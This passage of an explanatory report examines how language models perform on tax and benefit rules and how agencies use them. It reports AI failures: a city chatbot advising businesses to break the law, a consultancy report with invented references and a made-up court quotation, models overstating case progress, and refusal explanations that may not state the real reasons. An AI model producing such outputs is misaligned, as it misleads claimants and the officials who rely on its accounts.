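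GPT-4o scored 35.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A model that found 5 of 20 eligible households and wrongly approved 5 others would score 33. One of the researchers did the same job on 39 decisions and got 89.7% of them right. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but the gap was clearly large. The models often stopped asking questions too early, or asked for a child's age without first establishing that there was a child. GPT-4o's score rose to 55.6 when it first wrote a program to steer the interview. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores are mainly useful as a starting point.

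Newer models can still fail badly if they answer without first working through the steps. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models 91 SARA tax calculations and accepted any answer within 10% of the correct amount. GPT-5 mini, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, scored 96.7%. GPT-5.2, a later model, answered at once in this test and scored 29.7%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered at once and scored 17.9%. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning, it gave the exact amount in 73% of cases. An agency that turned this reasoning off to save money could therefore get much worse decisions from the same model.

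A margin of 10% is also too wide for paying benefits, since an answer of 360 euros would count as correct when the claimant is owed 400. GPT-5 mini's answers were within 1% of the correct amount 87.9% of the time.

For *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) chose 35 of the tax calculations for their difficulty and allowed an error of at most one dollar. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 44.4%, but with so few cases the uncertainty range is about 29% to 60%. A low score on hard cases does not predict the error rate in an ordinary caseload, but an agency's hard cases are often the ones that matter most to the people involved.

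OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presents a legal product based on GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in these tests and would probably score higher.

### New figures and conflicting facts

SARA has been public since 2020, so its cases may have been in the models' training data. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this by asking each model to pick out the original cases from among slightly reworded copies. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% on this test and GPT-4o about 25%. Some of the newer models' success may therefore come from memorized cases.

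The researchers then changed the numbers. They altered the incomes in the cases, or the amounts in the tax rules, or both, and recalculated the correct answers. The new rules were in the prompt. These are the shares of tax sums that four models got exactly right:

| Model | Original | New case figures | New rule figures | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 72% | 77% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 74% | 75% | 73% |
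| GPT-5 | 80% | 76% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |

The new rule figures resemble an amendment, such as the rise in the heating grant's limit from 1,400 to 1,500 euros. The three stronger models scored only three to six points lower with these figures, a difference of a handful of cases, so they mostly followed the figures they were given. Scores fell further when everything was changed at once. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 99% to 75% on yes-or-no questions involving numbers. Memory may explain only part of that drop, because many of the wrong statements in the new questions were off by just 1% to 5%, which makes them hard to reject without an exact calculation.

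Real files also contain gaps and contradictions. Sadowski and Chudziak removed a necessary figure from some cases and added a sentence contradicting a stated fact to others. The models could answer with a number or leave the answer blank. In one case, the text stated that Alice and Bob file jointly and also that they file separately. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the correct tax for separate returns, instead of leaving the answer blank.

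The four most accurate models generally left the answer blank when a figure was missing. That is safer than treating a missing income as zero, as a program might. But they left it blank in at most 15% of the cases with contradictory facts, and in 63% to 76% they returned the answer to the original case. When asked only to check the facts, not to calculate, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Using this check to block answers reduced accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points.

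In Mara's case, the population register might list two people while her letter mentions three. The rule-based program uses the register and never receives the letter. A language model has both in its prompt, but it may use one figure without mentioning the other unless the city adds a separate check.

### The same question twice

Accuracy is an average, and a claimant needs to know whether someone in the same position would have got the same answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US appeal cases in which one judge had disagreed with the other judges. They summarised the facts and the best argument for each side, and then gave each model the identical text 20 times. They used settings meant to remove chance. Even so, some questions produced a win for one party in some runs and for the other party in the rest:

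| Model (all from 2024) | Questions with changing answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% |

One possible cause is rounding. Computers can add the same long list of numbers in a different order each time, which can slightly change the rounded total. That difference may decide which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

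The questions were hard enough to divide judges, so a model that changes its answer is not necessarily making a legal mistake. A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently each time. Inconsistent answers are still a serious problem for a benefit office, where two parents with Ana's facts should not get different decisions because a server added numbers in a different order. The 2024 figures don't show how often this would happen now, but an agency can measure that cheaply by running a few hundred of its own cases several times.

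Rewording the facts did less damage. Kordjamshidi and colleagues paraphrased 172 yes-or-no cases without changing their meaning, and the average score hardly moved. But the average can hide changes in both directions. GPT-5.2's score rose from 86% to 92%, so roughly ten or more of its answers changed even though the facts were legally the same.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which adding an irrelevant clause to a school maths problem made even the strongest language models of the time less accurate. In law, however, the best-known experiment with irrelevant details produced a result that favoured the model.

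### Models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) asked GPT-4o to decide a mock appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the file varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges' decisions depended on sympathy for the defendant. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, as law students' decisions had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

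In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described another experiment, about which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

A decision-maker should behave this way when applying a rule like the heating grant's income limit. A model that isn't swayed by a claimant's likeable traits won't be swayed by dislikeable ones either, unlike the Dutch official who noticed which students came by car. The experiments are less reassuring about discretion. When Australian law changed from "must" to "may", officials had to consider whether cancelling a payment was the right response, so a sympathetic detail could be legally relevant. Posner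 and Saran's experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would use such a detail where the law called for it.

Language models have had more mixed results in judging open-textured terms such as "reasonable". Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel compared chatbots' judgements of what is reasonable with people's, and Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends.

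Even a consistent model can apply a contestable view of the law. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* tested five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it in every case and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9% of cases. When a programmer codes "living with" as a shared address, the code records that interpretation, but an agency may make an equally significant choice of interpretation without knowing it when it picks one model over another.

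Models can also write better legal explanations than experts. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the professors preferred the model's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is good evidence for using models to explain the law to people, but weaker evidence for using them to decide claims, where the facts are messy and one wrong figure can make the decision wrong even if the answer is well written.

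### Looking for errors in 10,000 claims

Suppose the city uses a language model for 10,000 heating grant claims a year, and 2% of the results are wrong in no particular pattern. Each randomly chosen result then has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that every result in a random sample is right is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each claim in the sample:

```
148 claims   0.98^148 = 0.0503
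149 claims   0.98^149 = 0.0493
```

With 149 checks, the city therefore has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The rarer the errors, the more claims somebody has to check:

| Share of results that are wrong | Random checks for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the checkers recognise every error. If they miss half of them, a real error rate of 2% looks like 1%, and they need 299 checks. Deciding each claim before seeing the model's answer helps them catch errors. Even checkers who recognise every error will find none in 149 checks about 22% of the time if 1% of results are wrong.

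The model got about 200 claims wrong, and on average the sample contains three of them. The city can correct those three and estimate how many other claims are wrong, but it does not know whose they are. To find the remaining 197 or so, it would have to check nearly every claim again.

A wrong rule in the program, such as the mistyped income limit of 1,300 euros, is much easier to deal with because the program can recalculate every affected grant overnight if the city has stored the necessary facts.

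Random checks are poor at finding systematic errors in small groups. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 claims involve separated parents and the system gets all 20 wrong. A random sample of 149 claims will include none of them about three times in four. A test case designed around parents like Ana and Tomas would reveal the error at once, so the city needs designed cases as well as random checks.

Language models' errors in applying legal rules come in patterns. Simpson and colleagues tested nested exceptions, in which one exception has an exception of its own. For example, a heating grant might require claimants to live in the city, but exempt those in hospital unless their stay has lasted more than a year. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, and all 70 answers were wrong.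 In every failure, the model refused somebody who qualified. On simpler English-language rules from UK immigration law, leading models got all 43 cases right.

An agency that ran each claim ten times and passed the claims with inconsistent results to an official would have caught none of these seven wrongful refusals. A prompt that stressed the exemptions cut wrongful refusals from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

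By April, the error rate on the spacecraft cases had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although the model still had the same name. An agency using the model would not know when the improvement happened, or which earlier refusals to reopen, unless it had been rerunning the same test cases every few days. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that deploys rule-based eligibility software, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the models fail, but they published their cases and reported the improvement.

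A wrong answer can help show whether a model's error is systematic. *GT-FENG* (2026) describes a test in which nine models each answer 153 questions twice about Medicaid income limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in every US state and Washington, D.C. The researchers compare each wrong figure with the limits for other states, other groups and earlier years. If a model repeatedly gives a neighbouring state's limit, the error is systematic and the agency can look for it in past answers. A figure that matches none of these limits is more likely to be an isolated error.

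### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the answer. The trace of Mara's claim is faithful because the program recorded each rule as it applied it. When a language model writes out steps before its answer, it calculates the answer partly from those steps, which is one reason GPT-5.2 did so much better with them. But the steps may not include everything that affected the answer. There is even less reason to assume that an explanation written after the answer is faithful, because it could not have affected the answer.

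If a department trained a model to write refusal letters that cite only lawful grounds, the letters might sound lawful even when the decisions are not. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment raises a related doubt. If the same model can write a sound analysis for either party on different runs, the analysis alone does not explain why one of them won.

An agency could also test the model's stated reasons by changing one detail at a time in files like Joan's. Suppose the model refuses Mara's claim and the letter gives her income as the reason. If the model still refuses when her income is much lower, income was not the whole reason. If changing only her name turns the refusal into an approval, the letter left out something that affected the decision.

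How much an explanation's faithfulness matters to a tribunal depends on the tribunal's task. A tribunal that can decide the claim afresh does not need to know how the model reached its answer. It can compare the letter with the rules and the file, see that Mara has two children, and award the grant. An unfaithful explanation can even help her if it contains a mistake she can point to. Faithfulness becomes important when the tribunal must decide whether the agency relied on something the law forbids, or whether the same fault affected other people. A letter that gives income as the reason for a refusal would then mislead the tribunal if the applicant's nationality made the difference.

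*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that in California's food assistance programme, the notice of a decision is often the only justification the public can see.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the strongest case against accepting a model's text as legal reasons. It argues that people accept a judge's opinion because it represents principled reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion, and it calls interpretation by current models "an attractive facade with nothing behind it". This objection has little force for the heating grant's income limit, because anyone can check the sum. It is much stronger for a term like "undue hardship", where two sound analyses can reach opposite results and a reader has no correct answer to compare them with.

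People's stated reasons do not reliably reflect how they decide either. Posner doubts that a model's stated reasons drive its decisions, but he also describes a gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them. The judges in the war crimes experiment were influenced by sympathy, which few judges would cite as a ground for a ruling. Dutch tax officials often gave no proper reason when they labelled parents malicious.

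A tribunal can test an official's reasons and a model's reasons in different ways. It can question an official, compare the answers with emails from the time, and draw conclusions if the official cannot explain a decision. Posner prefers a person for close calls for a similar reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Asking a model why it refused Mara would only produce more text. But a model can decide her claim a thousand times in an afternoon with one fact changed, which nobody could make an official do. This test is useful only if the agency has kept her full prompt and can still run the version of the model that refused her.

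## Language models in use by public agencies

Benchmarks test a model on its own, but in an agency its output goes to a claimant or an official, who may or may not notice a mistake. How much harm the mistake does depends largely on how close the output is to a decision with legal effect. Here is how three current uses compare:

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who checks it first | Does the person affected know? |
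|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: GOV.UK Chat, Britain | A user's question and official guidance | An answer with links | Nobody | Yes |
| Case files: asylum tools, Britain | Interview transcripts, or reports on other countries | A summary, or an answer to an official's question | The official who decides the claim | No |
| Draft decisions: unemployment appeals, Nevada | Hearing transcripts, evidence, state law and past appeals | A recommended decision | An appeals referee | Perhaps not |

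The language model does not make the final decision in any of these cases. Rule-based systems make the fully automated decisions, such as those on Dutch child benefit.

### Advice to the public

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024, reporters found that it was advising businesses to break the law. It failed to give the correct minimum wage and told users they could refuse cash, even though the city had banned businesses from doing so in 2020, as The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports.

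The New York City chatbot's answers also varied. According to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), a reader asked whether tenants can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered with a firm no. When reporters entered the same question twice, word for word, both replies were very different from the reader's. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the chatbot at the time, so the variation may not have been due to chance alone.

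Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's replies as legal advice. The warning moved the risk of wrong answers to business owners, who had come to the site to find out what the law required. In January 2026, The Markup reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would shut down the chatbot.

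Users of MyCity knew they were talking to a chatbot. But if a shop followed its advice and refused a customer's cash, the customer would not know that the advice came from the city's website. The customer also could not appeal, because the city had given advice but made no decision.

Britain's Government Digital Service began developing GOV.UK Chat in 2023 and tested it at length before a general release. It launched the chatbot in the government's mobile app on 14 May 2026 (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026), where users have to opt in. The chatbot draws on the government's published guidance and runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

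In Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), the developers report that accuracy rose from 76% in their earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers. In the pilots the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope, and staff reviewed more than 1,000 answers by hand, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. If both percentages apply to the same questions, 1,000 questions would produce:

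```
No answer             120
Accurate answer       792
Inaccurate answer      88
```

The 120 people who got no answer know they have to look elsewhere, but the 88 who got an inaccurate one probably don't. User surveys can't identify the second group. In one survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful, but someone who gets a clear but wrong answer may also find it useful.

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that one of the developers' six criteria is *groundedness*, meaning that an answer strictly follows the guidance the software has retrieved. Checking for this catches rules the model has invented, but not mistakes in the guidance. If the web page on the heating grant still gave the old income limit of 1,400 euros, an answer that repeated it would be grounded but wrong.

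The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British tax charity, tested the chatbot on tax after the launch. It found the chatbot helpful for pointing people to the right page but thought its accuracy might still be limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). This is compatible with the official figure of 90%, which is an average over all topics. The Open Data Institute (ODI) is releasing test questions about British government services and the code to run them, so outsiders can now make such checks on a larger scale.

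### Rule-based advice in Canada and the United States

In October 2025 Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, reported that Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, had answered only two of six tax questions correctly. The agency had spent 18 million Canadian dollars on it, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). The version Hogan's team tested was a rule-based system, not a language model, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six questions correctly.

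Six questions are too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy, because one that is right half the time would get two or fewer right in about a third of such tests. The audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres*, has much better evidence on the agency's human staff, whom the auditors telephoned 167 times. Staff gave accurate answers to 17% of general questions about individual tax and to just over 54% of those about business tax or benefits. They did much better on questions about a caller's own account, which a general chatbot cannot answer. Callers who wanted an agent waited 31 minutes on average.

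The Canada Revenue Agency gave its chatbot, Charlie, a language model in November 2025 and reported about 90% accuracy in tests before the release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. The agency had not yet confirmed that figure with real users. If it holds, the chatbot would be a large improvement for many Canadians with a general question.

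The US Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant is a rule-based system that asks taxpayers a fixed series of questions and then tells them, for example, whether they can deduct an expense. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky criticised it in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) for presenting simplified law as if it were the law itself. The assistant may give a plain yes or no even where the law is unsettled or has exceptions. A taxpayer who relies on that answer has little protection if the tax service later disagrees.

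Suppose the heating grant had a hardship exception, and the designers of a rule-based assistant left it out to keep the questions short. The assistant would tell everyone above the income limit that they don't qualify. Some people in hardship would never apply, so they would have no refusal to appeal. But a lawyer who read the assistant's questions could see that none of them was about hardship, and adding one question would fix the problem for everyone.

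A language model could mention the exception to a user who describes an unpaid heating bill but omit it for one who writes only "I earn 1,450 euros, do I qualify?" The city would have to try many wordings to find out how often the model omits the exception. Blank and Osofsky's criticism therefore applies to language models too, with the added difficulty that the simplification can change from one conversation to the next.

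### Summaries of case files

Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses two tools based on language models. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to more than 50 pages. The other, a search tool, answers officials' questions from the department's notes on conditions in other countries. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign briefing published by Open Rights Group in June 2026, reports that both use GPT-4o, by now an old model. The search tool has been available to all asylum decision-makers since July 2025. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026 (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026).

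Most of what is publicly known about their performance comes from pilots in 2024, which the department describes in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025):

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who used the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
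| Quality of the output | 9% of summaries inaccurate or incomplete | Enough information for 82% of queries, according to users |

The department also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tools. This is weak evidence about the summaries, because technical specialists had read every summary and removed the faulty 9% before officials in the pilot saw any. The comparison shows at most that good summaries do not make decisions worse. On 20 April 2026, a week before the launch, the Home Office still cited the 9% figure from 2024 when a member of Parliament asked for the tools' error rates.

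In ordinary use, the main safeguard is the official who decides the claim. Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. This is hard to reconcile with a saving of 23 minutes, about a third of the time officials spent reviewing a transcript. Officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and remembering the outline of a case may help them read the transcript faster, but they might also skip pages. The evaluation relied on times that officials recorded themselves and did not measure how much of each transcript they read.

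The pilot's designers also left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the tool simple. An official who doubted a sentence had to search 50 pages for its source, so some officials reported saving little time. Page references would make mistakes in the summary easier to spot, but they would not help officials notice facts the summary had left out.

Suppose an applicant, Samir, says on page 31 that the police searched his brother's house after he fled. The model's summary leaves this out, and the official misses it. The refusal letter doesn't mention the search, so Samir's lawyer can raise it on appeal without knowing that a model was involved. But the lawyer cannot tell whether the official thought the search unimportant or never read about it. If the tool often leaves out threats against relatives, the error affects many applicants, and no single appeal would reveal the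 pattern.

The Home Office would not tell Samir about the summary. It has said that it will not tell applicants when it has used AI, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. EIN, an immigration law website, reports on a legal opinion objecting that the tools create new text instead of just indexing the evidence, and may "filter out" crucial information. Open Rights Group argues that using the tools could be unlawful. It adds that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the principles of the government's AI Playbook, which was published before either tool was fully launched.

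*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which cases are hard to summarise. The researchers worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. They gave Llama 3.1 each of the 6,031 caseworker notes from 100 closed cases. The model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the sensitive records never left the researchers' control. It had to summarise each note and then decide from the summary whether the family was working on a goal in its plan, such as learning to control anger.

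One of the researchers had labelled all the notes by hand. The team measured agreement between the model and the researcher with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.604 for the shortest cases but only 0.402 for cases lasting 233 to 387 days. If the model and the researcher each labelled half the notes "yes", they would agree on about 80% of the notes at the first value and 70% at the second.

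The notes in long cases were no longer than the others, so note length alone does not explain the drop. Long cases more often involved courts, outside services and children living away from home. New problems also arose that the plan did not cover. In one example from the study, a parent under house arrest could no longer visit a child. The model's mistakes tended to overstate progress, so a manager who relied on it could believe a stalled case was going well.

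A larger model would probably do better. The study used closed files, so its labels affected no family and nobody has to challenge them. But the results suggest that the Home Office should report its error rate separately for simple and complicated claims. The pilots' 9% could be an average of a very low rate of faulty summaries for short interviews and a high rate for the longest ones, where officials have the strongest reason to rely on a summary.

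### Draft decisions in Nevada

People who are refused unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and writes a decision. The state's employment department has worked with Google since 2023 on a tool that drafts these decisions. Software transcribes the hearing, retrieves relevant law and earlier appeals, and gives them to a language model with the evidence. The model recommends approving, refusing or changing the claim, and the referee signs the draft or revises it.

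The department promised several safeguards in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. At least one referee would review every draft, and the department would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the tool. A committee would check for invented facts and bias every week during development and every quarter after launch. Google would not see claimants' personal details.

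Officials' accounts of the results are hard to reconcile. In May 2025 the state's chief information officer said the unemployment agency had been using an AI tool for a few months and that it was 99.99% accurate, according to StateScoop's *Nevada is using AI to prescreen unemployment claims*. The department then entered its appeals assistant for an award. The entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), claims greater consistency and a cut of up to 75% in the time to a decision, but gives no accuracy figure. Yet in March 2026 the department was still preparing to use the tool "in the coming weeks" because poor accuracy had delayed it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

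The earlier statements may have described trials, but they are still poor evidence about live use. The March account is more believable because it discloses problems. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or overlooked documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had since been fixed. A later opinion article in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as in use, but none of these accounts gives an error rate for real decisions.

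Nevada's backlog of unemployment appeals had fallen from more than 40,000 to under 5,000 by September 2024, months before the state's AI tool launched. The tool therefore did not clear most of the backlog, contrary to an official's suggestion in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

The time saved depends on how carefully the referees check. The tool takes about five minutes, and a department spokesperson expected the review to add 10 to 30. A decision would therefore take 15 to 35 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without the tool. The tool would save the most time on the hardest appeals, which also have the most evidence to check, and none on the simplest. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, argued that the state would get the savings it wanted only if the review was "very cursory".

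Unlike the officials in Michigan who let wrong fraud findings through, the referees heard the claimant speak at a hearing they held themselves, so they may notice if the draft gets her story wrong. They are less likely to notice a wrong statute, particularly if they use the tool to save themselves the legal research, which the department presents as one of its benefits.

The contract requires state workers to judge at least 90% of the tool's decisions correct. Suppose the tool just meets this standard on 1,000 real appeals. About 100 drafts would be wrong, and referees who check properly should change roughly that many. If they change only 20, about 80 wrong decisions have probably gone out with a referee's signature. The department has promised to investigate each disagreement, so it should be able to count them. Publishing that count next to the error rate from an independent check would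 show whether referees or the tool decide appeals in practice.

The department does not need a claimant's consent to have a model draft her decision, she can't opt out, and it is unclear whether the department will tell her. If the decision misstates the law, she can still challenge it in court, because the court can read the statute for itself. A factual error is more dangerous because the court may have to accept it once the referee signs the decision. For example, the draft might say that she resigned when she told the hearing that her employer dismissed her. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services explained that Nevada judges cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with their own. The claimant would need the transcript to show that nothing in the hearing supported the finding, and she has more reason to request it if she knows that a model wrote the draft.

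### Invented references in an official review

Language models have also been used in reviews of other systems. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the software that penalises job seekers. Deloitte was to examine whether the rules in the code could be clearly traced to the law and policy, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

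After the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published Deloitte's report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, flagged more than a dozen references to works that don't exist. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. The department had accepted the report without noticing the errors. In a letter published in the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework*, it then complained to Deloitte that they "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the work.

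Deloitte removed the invented material and rewrote the reference list. In the corrected version, it disclosed for the first time that it had used GPT-4o, through software that the department licensed and hosted, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Deloitte also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee of 439,000 Australian dollars, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

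The disclosure gives the tool's purpose as "traceability and documentation gaps". Tracing code to law was the main task of the review, so the model may have affected more than the footnotes. Readers can check a library catalogue to find out whether a cited book exists, but they would need the code to notice that the report had matched a coded rule to the wrong section of the act. The invented references don't prove that the report contained such mistakes, and the Ombudsman's separate investigation also found that the software was inconsistent with the law. But readers of the corrected report still can't tell which findings relied on the model.

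Job seekers who had lost payments could not appeal against the review, and until the correction they could not have known that a model had contributed to it. Publishing the report helped them, because someone with the right expertise could then check it without permission. Samir's lawyer could likewise check an interview summary against the transcript, but first has to find out that the summary exists.

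## Combining language models with explicit rules

At the Home Office and in Nevada, an official has to notice the language model's mistakes. A *hybrid system* leaves less to that official, because the language model handles only text and explicit rules compute or check the result. The city could build one for Mara's heating grant in three ways. A model could draft the program that applies the grant's rules, and staff would check the code before anyone used it. A model could interview Mara, and a program would apply the rules to determine the result. Or officials could decide as they do now, and software would compare each letter with the regulation before the city posts it.

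The kind of error to expect depends on what the language model is used for. If it drafts a wrong rule, the program repeats the error in every case the rule covers, whereas if it misreads a reply in Mara's interview, the error affects only her case.

### The model drafts the code

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments that a Georgetown University team ran between June 2024 and February 2025. The experiments covered food assistance and Medicaid in California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, plus food assistance in Alaska and Medicaid in Oklahoma. The team used GPT-4o in all four experiments and also used the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in the first.

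That experiment tested how well the models, without official documents, could answer questions such as who can get Medicaid in Texas. Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5. The answers averaged just over 4 for being up to date and for being specific to the state, but about 2.9 for completeness. They scored lowest for being up to date when a question mentioned a particular income, because the models often lacked the correct income limit.

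In the second experiment, software searched the states' official manuals, one of them 1,395 pages long, and added passages to GPT-4o's prompt. Accuracy averaged above 4 in every state, but completeness ranged from 1.7 to 3.2. When the team asked for Georgia's food assistance criteria, the answer began with an age range of 53 to 59, apparently from a passage about one group in a work programme. Some manuals were also hard for software to read, such as California's Medicaid rules, which included scanned pages with revoked policy crossed out in pen.

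The third experiment came closer to code. GPT-4o could not reliably identify the rules on its own, so the team wrote a template with blanks for it to fill in, such as the income limit for each family size. The team reported results for food assistance in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the manuals, GPT-4o got every income and asset limit wrong. With them, its only errors were in some of the values for Georgia's approval periods, Pennsylvania's deductions and Texas's monthly payments. The passage on Georgia's approval periods was missing from the document collection, but the model entered a value anyway.

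For the last experiment, GPT-4o had to write a program that determines whether a food assistance applicant in Georgia must register for work. The team supplied the right policy excerpt, so a failed search could not explain any errors. It tried three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Resulting program | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | Ran but was unstable, with incorrect results | Used the school status of 16- and 17-year-olds without ever requesting it |
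| Detailed instruction in eight steps | Ran, with partly correct results | Buried threshold values in the code, where they are hard to update |
| Summary first, then an outline, then code | Did not run | Treated every carer as exempt |

Working in stages gave the worst results because each stage lost some of the law. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register, but left out the exemptions for those who are unfit for work or care for a child under six. The outline then exempted all carers, regardless of whom they cared for. The law students in the bankruptcy experiment had left out exceptions in the same way when they drew flowcharts for their programmers.

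A missing school status crashes the program, so a programmer will find it quickly, but the exemption for every carer produces no error message. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives similar examples from a January 2024 model, including a check that was true whatever the facts. That model also left dates out of its rules unless prompted to include them, which would be a serious fault for any benefit with a qualifying day.

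### Newer models and better tests

The Georgetown team had no test cases written by policy experts. Later studies use newer models and measure the results more precisely. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8% of the time. This figure should be treated with care, because valid syntax means only that the code follows the grammar of the programming language, and a program with the wrong income limit can do that too.

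Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, compared generated code with rules in live use. The Dutch government publishes the decision models behind the website it runs for checking whether a permit is needed, for instance for a wind turbine. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the legal text, the questions to ask and the possible results, and had it write the logic connecting them. For 58 of the decision models, Graus ran the generated and official versions on 13,080 combinations of answers. On average, the two versions agreed on 51% to 53% of the combinations.

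GPT-5.1 made five attempts at each decision model. For a third of them, the best attempt matched the official model completely. But an agency coding a new law has no official model to compare with, so it would not know which attempt to keep. Graus also switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the scores.

A generated model's resemblance to the official version was a poor guide to its correctness. One model, on wind turbine noise, had nearly the same structure as the official version but agreed with it in only 30% of cases. Another, on alarm systems, looked quite different because GPT-5.1 had left out some steps, but those steps didn't affect the result and the model agreed with the official version in every case. A lawyer who checks only that each piece of code appears beside the right piece of law could approve the wind turbine model and reject the alarm system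 model.

The best results so far come from Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, who had models turn US tax forms into programs. Their method works cell by cell:

1. Software lists the cells of the form, and each cell becomes a small separate function.
2. The model writes each function from the official instructions for that cell.
3. Software runs the program on sample tax returns for which the correct value of every cell is known.
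4. Where a cell is wrong, the model rewrites that function, and the software runs the samples again.
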